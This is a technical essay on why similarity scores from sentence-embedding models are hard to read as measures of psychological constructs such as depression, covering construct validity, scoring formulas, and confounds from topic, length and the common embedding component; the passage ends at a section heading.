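# Why the outputs of text-embedding models are hard to map onto psychological constructs, and which explanation methods help

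## What does a sentence-embedding model return, and what is a psychological construct?

A sentence-embedding model is a neural network that converts a piece of text, usually a sentence or a short paragraph, into a fixed-length list of numbers called an embedding. Texts with similar meanings get similar embeddings, which makes the models useful for search engines and for sorting large collections of documents. More recently, psychologists have embedded something a person has written, compared it with the embedded statements of a questionnaire, and treated the result as a measurement of, for instance, how depressed the person is or how much control they believe they have over their life.

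Many readers would suspect depression if someone wrote "Most days I can't see the point of getting up" on an online forum. Given that sentence, an embedding model returns a list of perhaps 1,024 or 4,096 numbers, depending on the model, none of which is labeled "depression". To infer anything about the writer from these numbers, a researcher needs some arithmetic and, less obviously, a position on what depression is.

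### From a sentence to a vector

The software first splits the sentence into tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Each token starts with its own vector, an ordered list of numbers. The encoder, the main body of the network, then revises these vectors in a series of layers. BERT, the 2018 Google model that early sentence-embedding models build on, has 12 or 24 layers. In every layer, each token's vector takes in information from the vectors of the other tokens, so "point" gets a different vector here than it would in a sentence about needles. The encoder gets its parameters from pre-training on huge amounts of text. *Using large language models in psychology* (Demszky, Yang and colleagues, 2023) describes how the network predicts masked-out words or the next sentence, and how each prediction error leads to a small correction of the parameters.

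At this stage there is still one vector per token, about a dozen for the example. Pooling turns them into one vector for the whole sentence. Reimers and Gurevych (2019), in *Sentence-BERT*, tried three ways of doing it: taking the largest value in each position, keeping only the vector of a special marker that BERT places at the start of its input, and averaging. They made averaging the default:

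$$e(t)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}h_i$$

Here $h_i$ is the encoder's final vector for token $i$, $n$ is the number of tokens, and $e(t)$ is the embedding of text $t$. The average can't be straightforwardly separated into the contributions of individual words, because every $h_i$ contains information from the rest of the sentence.

Pooling alone works rather badly. Reimers and Gurevych tested it on seven collections of sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity, checking how well similarities between embeddings reproduced the order of the ratings. Averaged BERT vectors reached a mean rank correlation of .55, and the start marker's vector reached only .29. Both did worse than averaged vectors from GloVe (.61), an older technique that gives a word the same vector wherever it occurs.

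The remedy was to train the network further on pairs of sentences. Two copies of the encoder with identical parameters each process one sentence and pool the result, giving embeddings $u$ and $v$. A small classifier receives $u$, $v$ and the absolute differences $|u-v|$, and has to decide whether one sentence implies the other, contradicts it, or does neither. Its errors correct the encoder. After one pass through about a million labelled pairs, the mean correlation with human ratings rose to .75 for the smaller version of the model. Reimers and Gurevych also describe two other training goals. One pushes the similarity of $u$ and $v$ towards a rating that people gave the pair. The other uses triplets: an anchor sentence $a$, a sentence $p$ that should lie near it and a sentence $n$ that should not. Training then minimises

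$$\max\left(\lVert e(a)-e(p)\rVert-\lVert e(a)-e(n)\rVert+\epsilon,\;0\right)$$

which reaches zero once $p$ is closer to the anchor than $n$ by a margin of at least $\epsilon$.

So "similar" means whatever the people who assembled the training pairs took it to mean. In the triplet experiment, two sentences counted as similar if they came from the same section of a Wikipedia article. Current models differ from Sentence-BERT in architecture and training goal, but they are still trained on pairs of texts. In *From prediction to measurement*, Plank, Zlomuzica and colleagues scored depression with an English and German model. Its last round of training used 30 million pairs of German texts and was aimed at document retrieval. None of this training requires information about the writers' mental states.

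The usual measure of similarity between two embeddings is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}=\frac{\sum_k u_kv_k}{\sqrt{\sum_k u_k^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_k v_k^2}}$$

The vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a cosine of 24/25, or .96, while (3, 4) and (−4, 3) are at right angles and have a cosine of 0. Doubling a vector's length doesn't change the cosine, which depends only on direction. The cosine can range from −1 to 1, but Yanitski and Westbury (2026) point out in *semanticfa* that sentence embeddings almost never yield a value below zero. Even unrelated sentences score well above zero, because nearly all sentences have a good deal in common as pieces of language. A cosine of .4 therefore means little until one knows what other pairs score with the same model. A single coordinate also means little by itself. Plank and colleagues stress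 that the meaning of a text is spread over the whole vector, and that an embedding's position is informative only relative to other embeddings.

### What a construct is

*Text Psychometrics* (Low, Mair and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea of representing psychological traits as vectors to the psychologist L. L. Thurstone. In 1934, he had people judge whether adjectives such as "friendly" and "cheerful" fitted someone, then proposed plotting each adjective as a vector. Traits that go together point the same way, opposed traits point in opposite directions, and independent traits are at right angles. The cosine of the angle between two vectors gives the degree of relation. Embedding models use the same geometry with different data. A small angle between two adjectives in Thurstone's space means that people described by one tend to be described by the other, whereas in an embedding space it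 means that the two expressions are used similarly in text. The two will often agree, but the mathematics doesn't guarantee it.

Thurstone was looking for what psychologists now call a construct. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) defines a construct as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance". Depression is a construct in this sense. A clinician cannot observe it directly, but infers it from a pattern, such as a patient sleeping badly, crying, and reporting "little interest or pleasure in doing things" (the wording of a common screening question).

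Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures the construct it is supposed to measure. Nobody can compare a depression score directly with depression itself, so the evidence for its validity is indirect and comes in several kinds. Content evidence shows how much of the construct the score covers. Depression includes loss of sleep, appetite and interest, so a score that responds only to sad words misses much of it. Convergent evidence is agreement with other measures of the same construct, so a text score for depression should rise with people's scores on a depression questionnaire. Discriminant evidence (Plank and colleagues say "divergent") shows that the score rises less with measures of other constructs, such as anxiety, and ideally not at all with nuisance attributes, which are properties of a text, such as topic or length, that can change the score but aren't part of the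 construct. Criterion evidence shows that the score is related to something outside the test that depression should affect or accompany, such as a diagnosis or the number of visits to a clinic.

Cronbach and Meehl use an invented example to show why one correlation is not enough to establish what a test measures. A test correlates .50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. This supports the claim that the test predicts sweating, but it doesn't establish that the test measures proneness to anxiety, because the test might measure academic ambition instead. The test also correlates .68 with an established anxiety scale and .45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness, but hardly at all with social class or vocational aims. These further results make ambition an unlikely explanation.

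They also suggest putting rough bounds on validity. Suppose a creativity test correlates .40 with arithmetic knowledge, and creativity is by definition independent of such knowledge. Then at least $.40^2$, or 16%, of the test's reliable variance has nothing to do with creativity. If the test also correlates .60 with a laboratory task that requires some creativity, 36% is a tentative lower bound on the share that does reflect creativity. That share would then lie between 36% and 84%, a wide range, but more information than most text-based measures provide. Low and colleagues criticize studies of language models in psychology for mainly reporting how well the model predicts labels assigned by human coders, a standard of evidence that psychologists would not accept for a new questionnaire.

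That comparison may make questionnaires look more valid than they are. Schimmack argues in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few researchers have followed Cronbach and Meehl's advice to quantify construct validity, so the construct validity of many popular measures is unknown. If a text score agrees with one of these questionnaires, it is still uncertain whether the score measures the intended construct.

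Psychologists also disagree about what this evidence is evidence of. Cronbach and Meehl argue that a construct gets its meaning from a "nomological network", the system of laws that connects it to observable behaviour and to other constructs. On their view, two very different procedures measure the same thing if they occupy the same place in the network. They concede that psychology's networks are sketchy, and that we will be able to say what anxiety is only once we know all the laws involving it. Because the networks are sketchy, researchers often can't tell from the network alone whether the test, the theory or the study is at fault when a predicted correlation fails to appear.

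Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, propose a simpler and stricter definition, in which a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variation in the test's outcomes. On this account, as Yanitski and Westbury put it, a good match between predicted and observed correlations supports the claim that a test is valid but does not make it valid.

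The choice between the network and causal views matters for the sentence about getting up. A text score that responds only to signs of unemployment would correlate with depression questionnaires, and probably with diagnoses, because unemployed people are more often depressed. Someone who holds the network view can reject this score as a measure of depression only after testing it in a suitable group, such as unemployed people who differ in how depressed they are. Someone who holds the causal view has grounds to reject it as soon as they learn what it responds to, whatever the correlations. But the causal view requires both that differences in depression change what people write and that those changes in the writing change the score.

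Most work on personality and symptoms assumes a reflective model, in which the construct causes people's answers to the items, so the items should correlate. In a formative model, the items together make up the construct, as a divorce and a lost job might add up to "life stress", and they need not correlate.

### Three ways to turn an embedding into a score

Researchers mostly use one of three recipes. The plainest starts from a questionnaire. Take the items $q_1,\dots,q_m$ that state the presence of the construct, embed each one, average the embeddings, and compare the text with the average:

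$$c=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}e(q_j),\qquad s_{\text{centroid}}(t)=\cos\big(e(t),c\big)$$

This is the item-centroid score, published as Contextualized Construct Representation (CCR). Plank and colleagues build theirs from the 21 items of the Beck Depression Inventory, one of which reads "I am so sad and unhappy that I can't stand it". If all the embeddings have length 1, as they do in many models, the score equals the text's average cosine with the items, divided by a constant, so it ranks texts by how much they resemble the items on average.

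Questionnaire items resemble one another in style as well as in content, and a text could score high partly by sounding like a questionnaire. Plank and colleagues credit the anchored score, which is meant to deal with this, to Teitelbaum and Simchon (2025), in *Neural text embeddings in psychological research*. It uses items $p_j$ that state the presence of the construct and items $n_k$ that state its absence, and subtracts one average from the other:

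$$a=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}e(p_j)-\frac{1}{r}\sum_{k=1}^{r}e(n_k),\qquad s_{\text{anchored}}(t)=\cos\big(e(t),a\big)$$

If each item's embedding were the sum of a shared style vector $g$ and a vector for its content, $g$ would appear in both averages and cancel when one is subtracted from the other. Real embeddings may not have this form, so the cancellation is not guaranteed.

*Measuring Psychological States Through Semantic Projection* (Luongo, Marocco and Milano, 2026) uses a similar formula, $e(t)\cdot a/\lVert a\rVert$, which does not divide by the length of the text's embedding. Its anchors include "I felt happy" and "I felt depressed" from a standard depression scale. It puts the happy end at the positive pole, so a high score means fewer symptoms, the reverse of the convention above.

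The supervised score dispenses with anchors and needs people's answers instead. Researchers collect texts from participants who have also filled in the questionnaire, and fit a regression that predicts the questionnaire score $y_i$ of person $i$ from the embedding of that person's text. The standard choice is ridge regression, which penalises large coefficients because there are often more coordinates than people:

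$$\min_{b,\,w}\;\sum_i\big(y_i-b-w\cdot e(t_i)\big)^2+\alpha\lVert w\rVert^2,\qquad s_{\text{supervised}}(t)=b+w\cdot e(t)$$

Researchers choose the penalty weight $\alpha$ by trying many values, and they evaluate the fitted model on people whose data were not used to fit it.

All three methods choose one vector in embedding space ($c$, $a$ or $w$), called the construct direction, and estimate a text's level of the construct from its position along that vector. The wording of the items alone determines $c$ and $a$, whereas $w$ is fitted to data and can reflect anything that helps predict the answers, whether or not it is part of depression. Teitelbaum and Simchon recommend the questionnaire-based approach when the texts resemble the questionnaire in content, as when participants answer a related prompt, and they warn that directions derived from labelled examples need large and reliable training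 data. All three kinds of score have correlated with depression questionnaires, but the strength of the correlation depends considerably on what people were writing about.

### Two questions that need separate answers

Luongo and colleagues (May 2026), citing Demszky and colleagues, write that it remains unclear how the outputs of language models used as psychological instruments map onto psychological constructs, and which aspects of the input drive those outputs.

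Answering the question about constructs requires data about people, because it concerns how scores relate to people. The question about input concerns the computation that turns a text into a number, so in principle a researcher could answer it for the example sentence using only that sentence, the model and the scoring formula.

Suppose an explanation shows that most of a sentence's depression score comes from the phrase "can't see the point", and that the explanation is faithful, meaning it reflects what the model computes rather than just looking convincing. The sentence could appear in patients' descriptions of their past two weeks or in song lyrics quoted by fans. The embedding, score and explanation would be the same in both cases, but the score has a fair chance of tracking depression among the patients and very little chance among the fans. Even a complete explanation of how the model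 computes the score therefore doesn't establish whether the score is a valid measure of depression.

Two models' scores can also correlate equally well with a depression questionnaire in some sample for different reasons. One model might respond to expressions of hopelessness, and the other to mentions of beds and mornings, which happened to be more common among the depressed people in that sample. The convergent evidence for both models is identical, so those correlations can't show that the second model is likely to give a high score to text unrelated to depression, such as a mattress review.

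## Why does a high similarity score not show that a construct is present?

A mattress review and a depressed person's account of their mornings may both mention beds, sleep and getting up. Their embeddings are probably fairly close, and the cosine alone doesn't show whether that closeness comes from mood or from the shared subject matter. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Proxy Presumption* that much published work ignores this ambiguity. They write that researchers compute a convenient geometric quantity, usually a cosine, and call it novelty, creativity or bias without checking that it measures those things. Li and colleagues call this "measurement by renaming".

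### A text as construct plus nuisance

In their model, a document $D$ depends on the level $c$ of the construct and on a vector $z$ of nuisance attributes such as topic, length and authorship. An encoder turns $D$ into an embedding $e$, and a scoring formula $f$ turns $e$ into an estimate $\hat c=f(e)$. Many combinations of $c$ and $z$ could produce the same score.

To show what cosine does with such a mixture, Li and colleagues imagine a better encoder than anyone has. One block of its coordinates contains only the construct and the other only nuisance, so that $e=[c;z]$. The dot product of two embeddings is then $c_i\cdot c_j+z_i\cdot z_j$, the squared length of each is $\lVert c\rVert^2+\lVert z\rVert^2$, and the cosine becomes

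$$\cos(e_i,e_j)=\frac{c_i\cdot c_j+z_i\cdot z_j}{\sqrt{\lVert c_i\rVert^2+\lVert z_i\rVert^2}\,\sqrt{\lVert c_j\rVert^2+\lVert z_j\rVert^2}}$$

Suppose an embedding has one coordinate for the construct, with 1 for hopeless and −1 for hopeful, and two for topic, with (3, 0) for work and (0, 3) for family. A hopeless text and a hopeful text about work have embeddings (1; 3, 0) and (−1; 3, 0). Their cosine is (−1 + 9)/10, or .8. Two hopeless texts, one about work and one about family, have embeddings (1; 3, 0) and (1; 0, 3). Their cosine is (1 + 0)/10, or .1. The pair with opposite moods therefore scores higher than the pair with the same mood. The opposite-mood pair is also closer in Euclidean distance, with a squared distance of 4 compared with 18.

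If the construct accounts for the same share $w$ of both embeddings' squared length, the cosine is a weighted average:

$$\cos(e_i,e_j)=w\,\cos(c_i,c_j)+(1-w)\,\cos(z_i,z_j)$$

In the example, $w$ is .1, so topic gets nine tenths of the weight. The algebra doesn't require $w$ to be small, but there is some reason to expect it. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) describes transformers that learned to make several judgements about artificial English sentences. In one late layer, the identity of the nouns took up most of the variance. Valence, which had three possible values, took up more than tense, which had two. Topic has thousands of possible values and hopelessness has few, so topic might get the larger share of an embedding even in a model that represents both accurately.

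The problem in this example is worst for scores that compare whole texts, including the item-centroid score, because questionnaire items have their own topics, such as sleep, appetite and crying. An anchored score is less affected by topic. If the anchors are (1; 3, 0) and (−1; 3, 0), their difference is (2; 0, 0), which points along the construct and contains no topic. Both hopeless texts then score .32 and the hopeful one scores −.32. Topic still affects the score, because the cosine divides by the length of the whole embedding. An equally hopeless text with twice as much topical content, (1; 6, 0), scores only .16. The topic cancels in the difference only because the two anchors match on it exactly, and a researcher working with real items has to arrange and check that match.

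### What the rotation argument proves

Real encoders don't label their coordinates. Li and colleagues adapt an earlier proof about unsupervised learning to argue that training on texts alone can't guarantee that an encoder separates $c$ from $z$. They assume that the hidden factors, $h=[c;z]$, are independent and normally distributed with the same variance (an isotropic Gaussian), and that training only maximizes the probability of the observed texts.

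Let $G$ be the process that turns factors into texts, and let $R$ be any rotation. A cloud of isotropic Gaussian points looks the same after a rotation, so $h'=Rh$ has the same distribution as $h$. Now define another process, $G'(x)=G(R^\top x)$. Applied to the rotated factors it gives

$$G'(h')=G(R^\top Rh)=G(h)=D$$

Both descriptions produce the same texts with the same probabilities, so no amount of text can distinguish between them. In the rotated description, the first factor might be $.71c+.71z_1$, an equal mix of hopelessness and a topic. Li and colleagues conclude that the construct is "inextricably mixed" with the nuisance attributes.

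The proposition shows that nobody can know which direction in an embedding is the construct without information from outside the texts, such as questionnaire answers or the wording of anchor items. This rules out treating a single coordinate, or the direction of greatest variance, as depression without such evidence. But "inextricably" is too strong, because the proposition doesn't show that the information is missing from the embedding. A rotation doesn't make the construct harder to predict for someone who has labels. If $c=w\cdot h$ and $h'=Rh$, then $c=(Rw)\cdot h'$, and $Rw$ is exactly as long as $w$, so ridge regression on the rotated embeddings reaches the same fit at the same penalty. Undoing a rotation also wouldn't repair the scores of .8 and .1. They came from an encoder with no rotation, and rotation leaves every cosine unchanged, because $(Ru)\cdot(Rv)=u\cdot v$.

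The independence assumption is more doubtful than the rotation. In data about people, $c$ and $z$ are usually correlated. For example, depressed people may write more about illness or unemployment. Ridge regression shrinks coefficients most along the directions in which embeddings vary least. If hopelessness accounts for little of the variance and a correlated topic accounts for a lot, the fitted direction will tilt towards the topic, and the labels will not have identified the construct.

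Factors can also be mixed in ways that are harder to undo than a rotation. *Separating common from salient patterns with Contrastive Representation Learning* (2024) notes that non-linear models are generally not identifiable, meaning that the data don't determine the true factors. It lists two known remedies, which are to constrain the encoder or to supply an auxiliary variable that makes the factors independent once its value is known. A linear regression may fail to undo non-linear mixing, however many labels there are.

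### Does training on pairs solve the problem?

The proposition doesn't quite apply to sentence encoders, because they are trained on pairs of texts, and the pairing provides information that the texts alone don't contain. Contrastive training pulls the embeddings of paired texts together and pushes those of unrelated texts apart. Theoretical work examines what this training recovers if hidden factors generate each example.

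Other results are more favourable than Li and colleagues' proposition. *The Loss Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a 2021 proof by Zimmermann and colleagues that a standard contrastive loss recovers the true factors up to an orthogonal transformation (a rotation or reflection). This is the same ambiguity as before, and it is harmless to cosines and regression. *Towards a Unified Framework of Contrastive Learning for Disentangled Representations* (2023) covers a wider range of conditions but guarantees only that the recovered factors match the true ones up to an affine map, which can also stretch some directions and shift the origin.

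Cosine similarity can change when an encoder stretches some coordinates more than others. If it doubles the topic coordinates in the example, the hopeless and hopeful texts about work become (1; 6, 0) and (−1; 6, 0), and their similarity rises from .8 to .95, although the texts and the information in their embeddings are unchanged. *Identifiable Contrastive Learning with Automatic Feature Importance Discovery* (2023) describes a corresponding issue in evaluation, where a linear model fitted to labels can compensate for such a transformation, but methods that look up a text's nearest neighbours may give different results.

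A more serious difficulty is that contrastive training recovers what the paired examples share. According to *The Loss Is Not Enough*, von Kügelgen and colleagues proved in 2021 that if two versions of an example have the same content but differ in style, training isolates the content as a block. *Identifiability Results for Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (Daunhawer, Bizeul and colleagues, 2023) extended this result to pairs of different kinds, such as images and captions. Factors inside the block can still be mixed with one another. *InfoNCE* (2024) shows that when some factors vary more within pairs than others, only those that vary equally remain mixed.

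Whether an embedding preserves a psychological construct therefore depends a lot on whether the paired training texts share it. Typical pairs include a question and its answer, or two posts from one Reddit conversation. Both texts are about the same topic, but a despairing question may well get a cheerful answer. If the theory carries over to text, training preserves the topic and favors encoders that discard the asker's mood. That would be worse than a rotation, because no regression can recover discarded information. Supervised scores do correlate with depression questionnaires, so encoders evidently keep some useful information, though part of it may be topic.

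The theorems also depend on idealised conditions, such as an invertible process that generates the data and sufficiently varied pairs. *The Loss Is Not Enough* proves that with too little variety, an encoder that distorts the factors can achieve a lower loss than any encoder that preserves their geometry. The clearest result about text concerns simpler embeddings built from how often words occur together. *When Can We Work in Embedding Space?* (2026) shows that if documents are mixtures of hidden topics, the closeness of two such document embeddings reflects how similar the documents' topic mixtures are. The theory does not cover transformer embeddings. Where it applies, similarity measures a psychological construct only to the extent that the construct is a mixture of topics.

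### The choice of formula

Removing the nuisance attributes would still leave what Li and colleagues call metric indeterminacy, meaning that no theory specifies which geometric function of $c$ corresponds to the construct. Suppose a perfect encoder gives a mildly depressed text a $c$ of 1 and a severely depressed text a $c$ of 5, with nothing else in the embedding. Their cosine is 1, the highest possible value, because both numbers are positive, but the distance between them is 4. Someone screening for any sign of depression might accept the cosine, but it's useless for tracking severity.

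Researchers have not agreed on what kind of similarity a score should express. Opitz, Möller and colleagues (2025) point out in *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* that a similarity score can mix closeness of meaning with relatedness, paraphrase, relevance and token overlap.

The choice of similarity formula can reverse a finding. *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (Liu and Shu, 2026) reanalysed an experiment by Doshi and Hauser in which writers who saw a story idea from an AI produced stories more alike than those of unassisted writers. Liu and Shu embedded the 293 stories with three encoders, and ordinary cosines reproduced the effect with all three. They then applied a common correction, which subtracts the average embedding of all the stories and rescales what is left to length 1. After the correction, the AI-assisted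 stories looked *less* alike than the unassisted ones, by .23 to .39 standard deviations depending on the encoder.

The effect reversed because the AI-assisted stories lay closer to the overall average. Subtracting that average left them with shorter vectors, and rescaling magnified the noise in these vectors until it dominated their directions. When Liu and Shu measured each story's squared distance from the average of the other stories in its condition, without rescaling, the original effect returned at .29 to .52 standard deviations. All of these ways of measuring how alike stories are seem reasonable.

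Li and colleagues reject the objection that large enough models will learn to tell concepts from nuisance. They argue that a perfect encoder would preserve all the information in a text, including nuisance, so larger models produce more faithful embeddings without separating $c$ from $z$. This seems right for raw cosines, since the encoder in the worked example made no errors. It is less convincing for supervised and anchored scores, because a better encoder may represent hopelessness more distinctly, making it easier for a regression to detect. Larger models can therefore improve measurement, but only together with labels or well-chosen anchors, and a high cosine from even the best encoder could still be due to nuisance content such as beds.

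### Nouns, and who did what to whom

*Representation biases in sentence transformers* (Nikolaev and Padó, 2023) reports an early experiment on how large the nuisance share is in practice. Nikolaev and Padó generated sentences from templates, such as "The cat quickly vanishes," formed 32,640 pairs, and fitted a regression that predicted a pair's standardised cosine from the parts the two sentences shared. With all-mpnet-base-v2 (MPNet below), an encoder trained on more than a billion pairs, sharing a subject raised the similarity by 2.26 standard deviations, sharing a verb by .74 and sharing an adverb by .33. For averaged vectors from plain BERT, which lacks the fine-tuning that gives similar sentences similar embeddings, the figures for subject and verb were 1.27 and .58.

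In sentences with an object, it hardly mattered which noun was the subject and which was the object. Two sentences with the same subject and the same object scored 2.98 standard deviations higher in similarity than sentences with no nouns in common. When the nouns were swapped, as in "the cat chased the dog" and "the dog chased the cat", the gain was still 2.85. Sharing the verb added .73. Nikolaev and Padó conclude that these embeddings mostly reflect a sentence's topic and much less what the sentence says about that topic. They suspect this comes from the training data, because questions and conversations keep returning to the same people and things while the actions vary. This is roughly what one would expect from the theory of contrastive learning.

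The preference for nouns was weaker in longer sentences. With three verbs and three objects per sentence, noun overlap had a coefficient of .93 and verb overlap .78. In sentences with three nouns, sharing an adverb raised the similarity about as much as sharing one more noun did. The sentences were artificial, and the slots never contained synonyms, so the study can't separate sensitivity to words from sensitivity to meanings. Still, the result for swapped roles is worrying for psychological measurement, because "I shouted at my father" and "My father shouted at me" should get very different scores on a measure of aggression.

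*Compositionality and Sentence Meaning* (Fodor, De Deyne and Suzuki, 2024) compared encoders with human judgement on this kind of change. Its dataset, STS3k, has 2,800 sentence pairs, each with about 20 similarity ratings, drawn from 501 people in total. Some pairs are ordinary, and others are adversarial. The adversarial pairs mostly rearrange the same words, as in "The professor asked the student for help" and a version where the student asks the professor. The table gives rank correlations between each method's similarities and the human ratings.

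| Method | Ordinary pairs | Adversarial pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Averaged word vectors | .800 | −.291 |
| Sentence-BERT (MPNet version) | .866 | .145 |
| OpenAI embeddings | .890 | .184 |
| DefSent | .868 | .494 |
| Role-by-role comparison | .652 | .647 |

The raters were consistent, with a reliability of .940 on the adversarial pairs, so vague human judgements don't explain the low correlations. Fodor and colleagues designed these pairs to defeat word overlap, so the low correlations show how much of the good performance on ordinary pairs could come from shared words. Averaged word vectors, which ignore word order, reach .800 on the ordinary pairs. The low correlations don't estimate performance on everyday text.

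DefSent is a model fine-tuned on words paired with their dictionary definitions. It was slightly behind OpenAI's commercial embeddings on ordinary pairs but .31 ahead on adversarial ones, which suggests that the choice of training pairs matters a good deal, whatever the model's general quality. The method in the last row has no sentence encoder. It splits each sentence into roles, such as agent and patient, and compares matching roles using fixed word vectors. It loses accuracy on ordinary pairs but almost none on rearranged ones. Fodor and colleagues had to correct some of the automatic role assignments by hand.

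The article was submitted in December 2023, so even its newest encoder is now old. *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?* (2025) found a related pattern in large language models. Among sentences with the same structure, those with different meanings had more similar representations than those with nearly the same meaning. Human judges ranked them the other way round. However, the sentences with nearly the same meaning used near-synonyms, so shared vocabulary may again explain part of the result. The study also examined the models' internal layers, not the output of an encoder trained for similarity.

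### Topic and style

Topic also affects similarity scores in natural text. Liu and Shu used MPNet embeddings to measure how similar comments from different discussions were each week in two political Reddit forums over 366 weeks. As a rough indicator of a shared news topic, they also computed how strongly each week's comment embeddings lined up along a single main direction. That indicator explained 78% of the weekly variance in similarity in one forum and 44% in the other.

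Similarity rose sharply at the time of 30 political events chosen in advance and returned to normal by the sixth week. The rise disappeared when Liu and Shu removed the main direction from the embeddings. Similarity among replies to the same post didn't increase either. People were discussing the same news, and there was no sign that they had begun to write alike. One direction is a crude stand-in for topic and could include some shared style. Liu and Shu present the analysis as a demonstration of the problem, not as a solution.

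Style is harder to test because people who write differently also tend to write about different things, so a model can appear to recognise an author's style by recognising the topic. *STEB* (2026), a benchmark for style embeddings, therefore holds topic constant where it can. It keeps the natural differences in length between its sources, so a model could still use length as a shortcut. Nikolaev and Padó's templates provide one small controlled result. When two sentences ended in the same punctuation mark (a full stop or an exclamation mark), their similarity under MPNet was .24 standard deviations higher, not much less than the increase from sharing an adverb.

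### The common component and length

Part of every embedding is the same whatever the text. Ren, Sun and Liang (2025), in *Correcting Mean Bias in Text Embeddings*, averaged the embeddings of 100,000 Wikipedia sentences for each of 38 models. The length of the average $\mu$ ranged from .19 to .86 across models, compared with 1 for each individual embedding. It would be close to zero if the embeddings' directions were evenly spread. For one multilingual model, the average over ten languages pointed almost the same way as the average for English alone, with a cosine of .97.

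For embeddings of length 1, the expected cosine between two randomly chosen texts is $\lVert\mu\rVert^2$, where $\mu$ is the mean embedding. The average cosine between unrelated Wikipedia sentences therefore ranges from about .04 to .74 across the models, so a cosine of .7 is far above average in one model and below average in another. The average also depends on the texts. BGE-base-en-v1.5 has a $\mu$ of length .59 on Wikipedia, which implies an average cosine of .35, but Liu and Shu got .52 with the same model on Reddit comments.

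Removing all of this unevenness can make embeddings perform worse. Ren and colleagues tried several corrections on five models. Removing the common direction improved average benchmark scores by less than one percentage point in four models and lowered the score slightly in the fifth. A more drastic correction, which equalises the variance in all directions, lowered every model's score by .6 to 5.2 points, so some of the unevenness is evidently useful. If all texts were equally close to $\mu$, the common component would raise all scores together without changing their order.

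A similarity score can depend partly on text length. Liu and Shu cut each of 20,000 Reddit comments to its first 10, 20, 40, 80 or 150 words. Going from 10 to 150 words raised the average cosine similarity between comments from .904 to .968 with DeBERTa, an encoder not trained for sentence similarity, and from .452 to .612 with BGE, which has such training. With MPNet, the average stayed between .125 and .151.

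The DeBERTa effect was enough to produce a false discovery. An earlier study by Liu had found that conservatives' Reddit comments became more alike, relative to their previous trend, after ChatGPT appeared, while liberals' comments changed far less. The conservatives' comments had shrunk from an average of 109 words in 2019 to 61 in 2022 and then stopped shrinking. When Liu and Shu replaced every comment with a random one of about the same length, they still found 81% of the difference between the two groups.

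Averaging offers a plausible explanation. Suppose a text consists of $n$ passages, each with a vector $\mu+d_i$, where the deviations $d_i$ are unrelated to one another and have mean squared length $\sigma^2$. Pooling keeps $\mu$ intact while the deviations partly cancel, so two unrelated texts have a cosine of roughly

$$\frac{\lVert\mu\rVert^2}{\lVert\mu\rVert^2+\sigma^2/n}$$

If $\lVert\mu\rVert^2$ equals $\sigma^2$, this is .5 for texts of one passage, .8 for texts of four and .91 for texts of ten. Repeating one passage ten times would not raise it, because identical deviations don't cancel. *Pooling and Semantic Shift* (2026) similarly argues that pooling and changes of content within a text may cause the effects usually blamed on length. It compares texts that repeat one sentence with texts that join neighbouring or random sentences. The distinction between length and content also affects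 how to interpret the truncation experiment. Liu and Shu describe the content as fixed, but the first ten words of a comment contain less content than the first 150.

*An Automated Length-Aware Quality Metric for Summarization* (2025), by contrast, reports no significant correlation between text length and any single embedding coordinate across 4,410 examples, and concludes that length alone is unlikely to shift cosines much. But the correlations had a standard deviation of about .2, whereas chance would produce about .015 with that many independent examples. The result therefore looks more like many modest correlations than none, and these can add up in a cosine, which sums over all coordinates. MPNet's nearly flat results suggest that the encoder also matters.

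These experiments compare texts with other texts, but the problem probably extends to item-centroid scores. With DeBERTa and BGE, longer comments were closer to the average direction of the corpus, and closeness correlated with the logarithm of length at .52 and .60. The average embedding of a questionnaire's items also contains the common component. With such an encoder, a text can therefore score higher for depression just because it is longer. If depressed participants write shorter answers than other participants, the score will understate the difference between the groups.

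## Do questionnaire items with similar embeddings get similar answers?

Questionnaire items avoid some of these problems. They are short and similar in length, and thousands of people have answered the popular ones. If embeddings capture what items measure, people who agree with one item should tend to agree with others whose embeddings are similar. Researchers test this by taking every pair of items in a questionnaire and comparing the cosine similarity of their embeddings with the correlation between people's answers to the two items.

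### How far wording predicts answers

The idea that similar items get similar answers is older than sentence embeddings. Yanitski and Westbury review a 2014 study by Arnulf and colleagues, who estimated the similarity of items in organisational surveys with latent semantic analysis, an early technique that represents words by the texts they occur in. Across three samples, similarity explained 47% to 79% of the variance in the correlations between answers. Adding information about which scale each item belonged to raised this to between 68% and 87%. These percentages are somewhat inflated, because Arnulf and colleagues calculated them on the same item pairs they used to fit their regressions.

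The same approach explained almost nothing on a five-factor personality inventory. Arnulf and colleagues tentatively suggested that such inventories ask about a wide range of past behaviour, so the answers contain information that the wording doesn't. But later studies with sentence embeddings found structure in personality inventories, so the poor result was probably due in part to the older technique.

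Hommel and Arslan (2025) trained a sentence-embedding model to predict correlations between items, then tested it on new items in a preregistered study. After adjustment for sampling error, the predictions correlated .59 with the observed correlations between single items (35% of the variance) and .84 with those between whole scales (71%). Scales are presumably easier to predict because averaging items partly cancels out their individual quirks. These figures don't show how well cosine similarity between ordinary embeddings would predict the correlations, because this model had learned from people's answers to other items.

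Wulff and Mata (2025) also fine-tuned a model on the correlations between people's answers to 200,000 pairs of items, then applied it to the names of scales as well as their items. Two scales can have similar names but dissimilar items (a "jingle" fallacy), or dissimilar names but similar items (a "jangle" fallacy). Wulff and Mata flagged 504 possible cases among 459 personality scales with 4,452 items, though the number depends on their cutoff and they want experts to judge the candidates. In another study that Yanitski and Westbury describe, the perseverance items of a grit scale did overlap in this way, clustering with items for conscientiousness, and the two traits also correlate strongly in people's answers. A text score that agrees with a grit questionnaire might therefore be measuring conscientiousness.

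### Fifty items and 874,434 people

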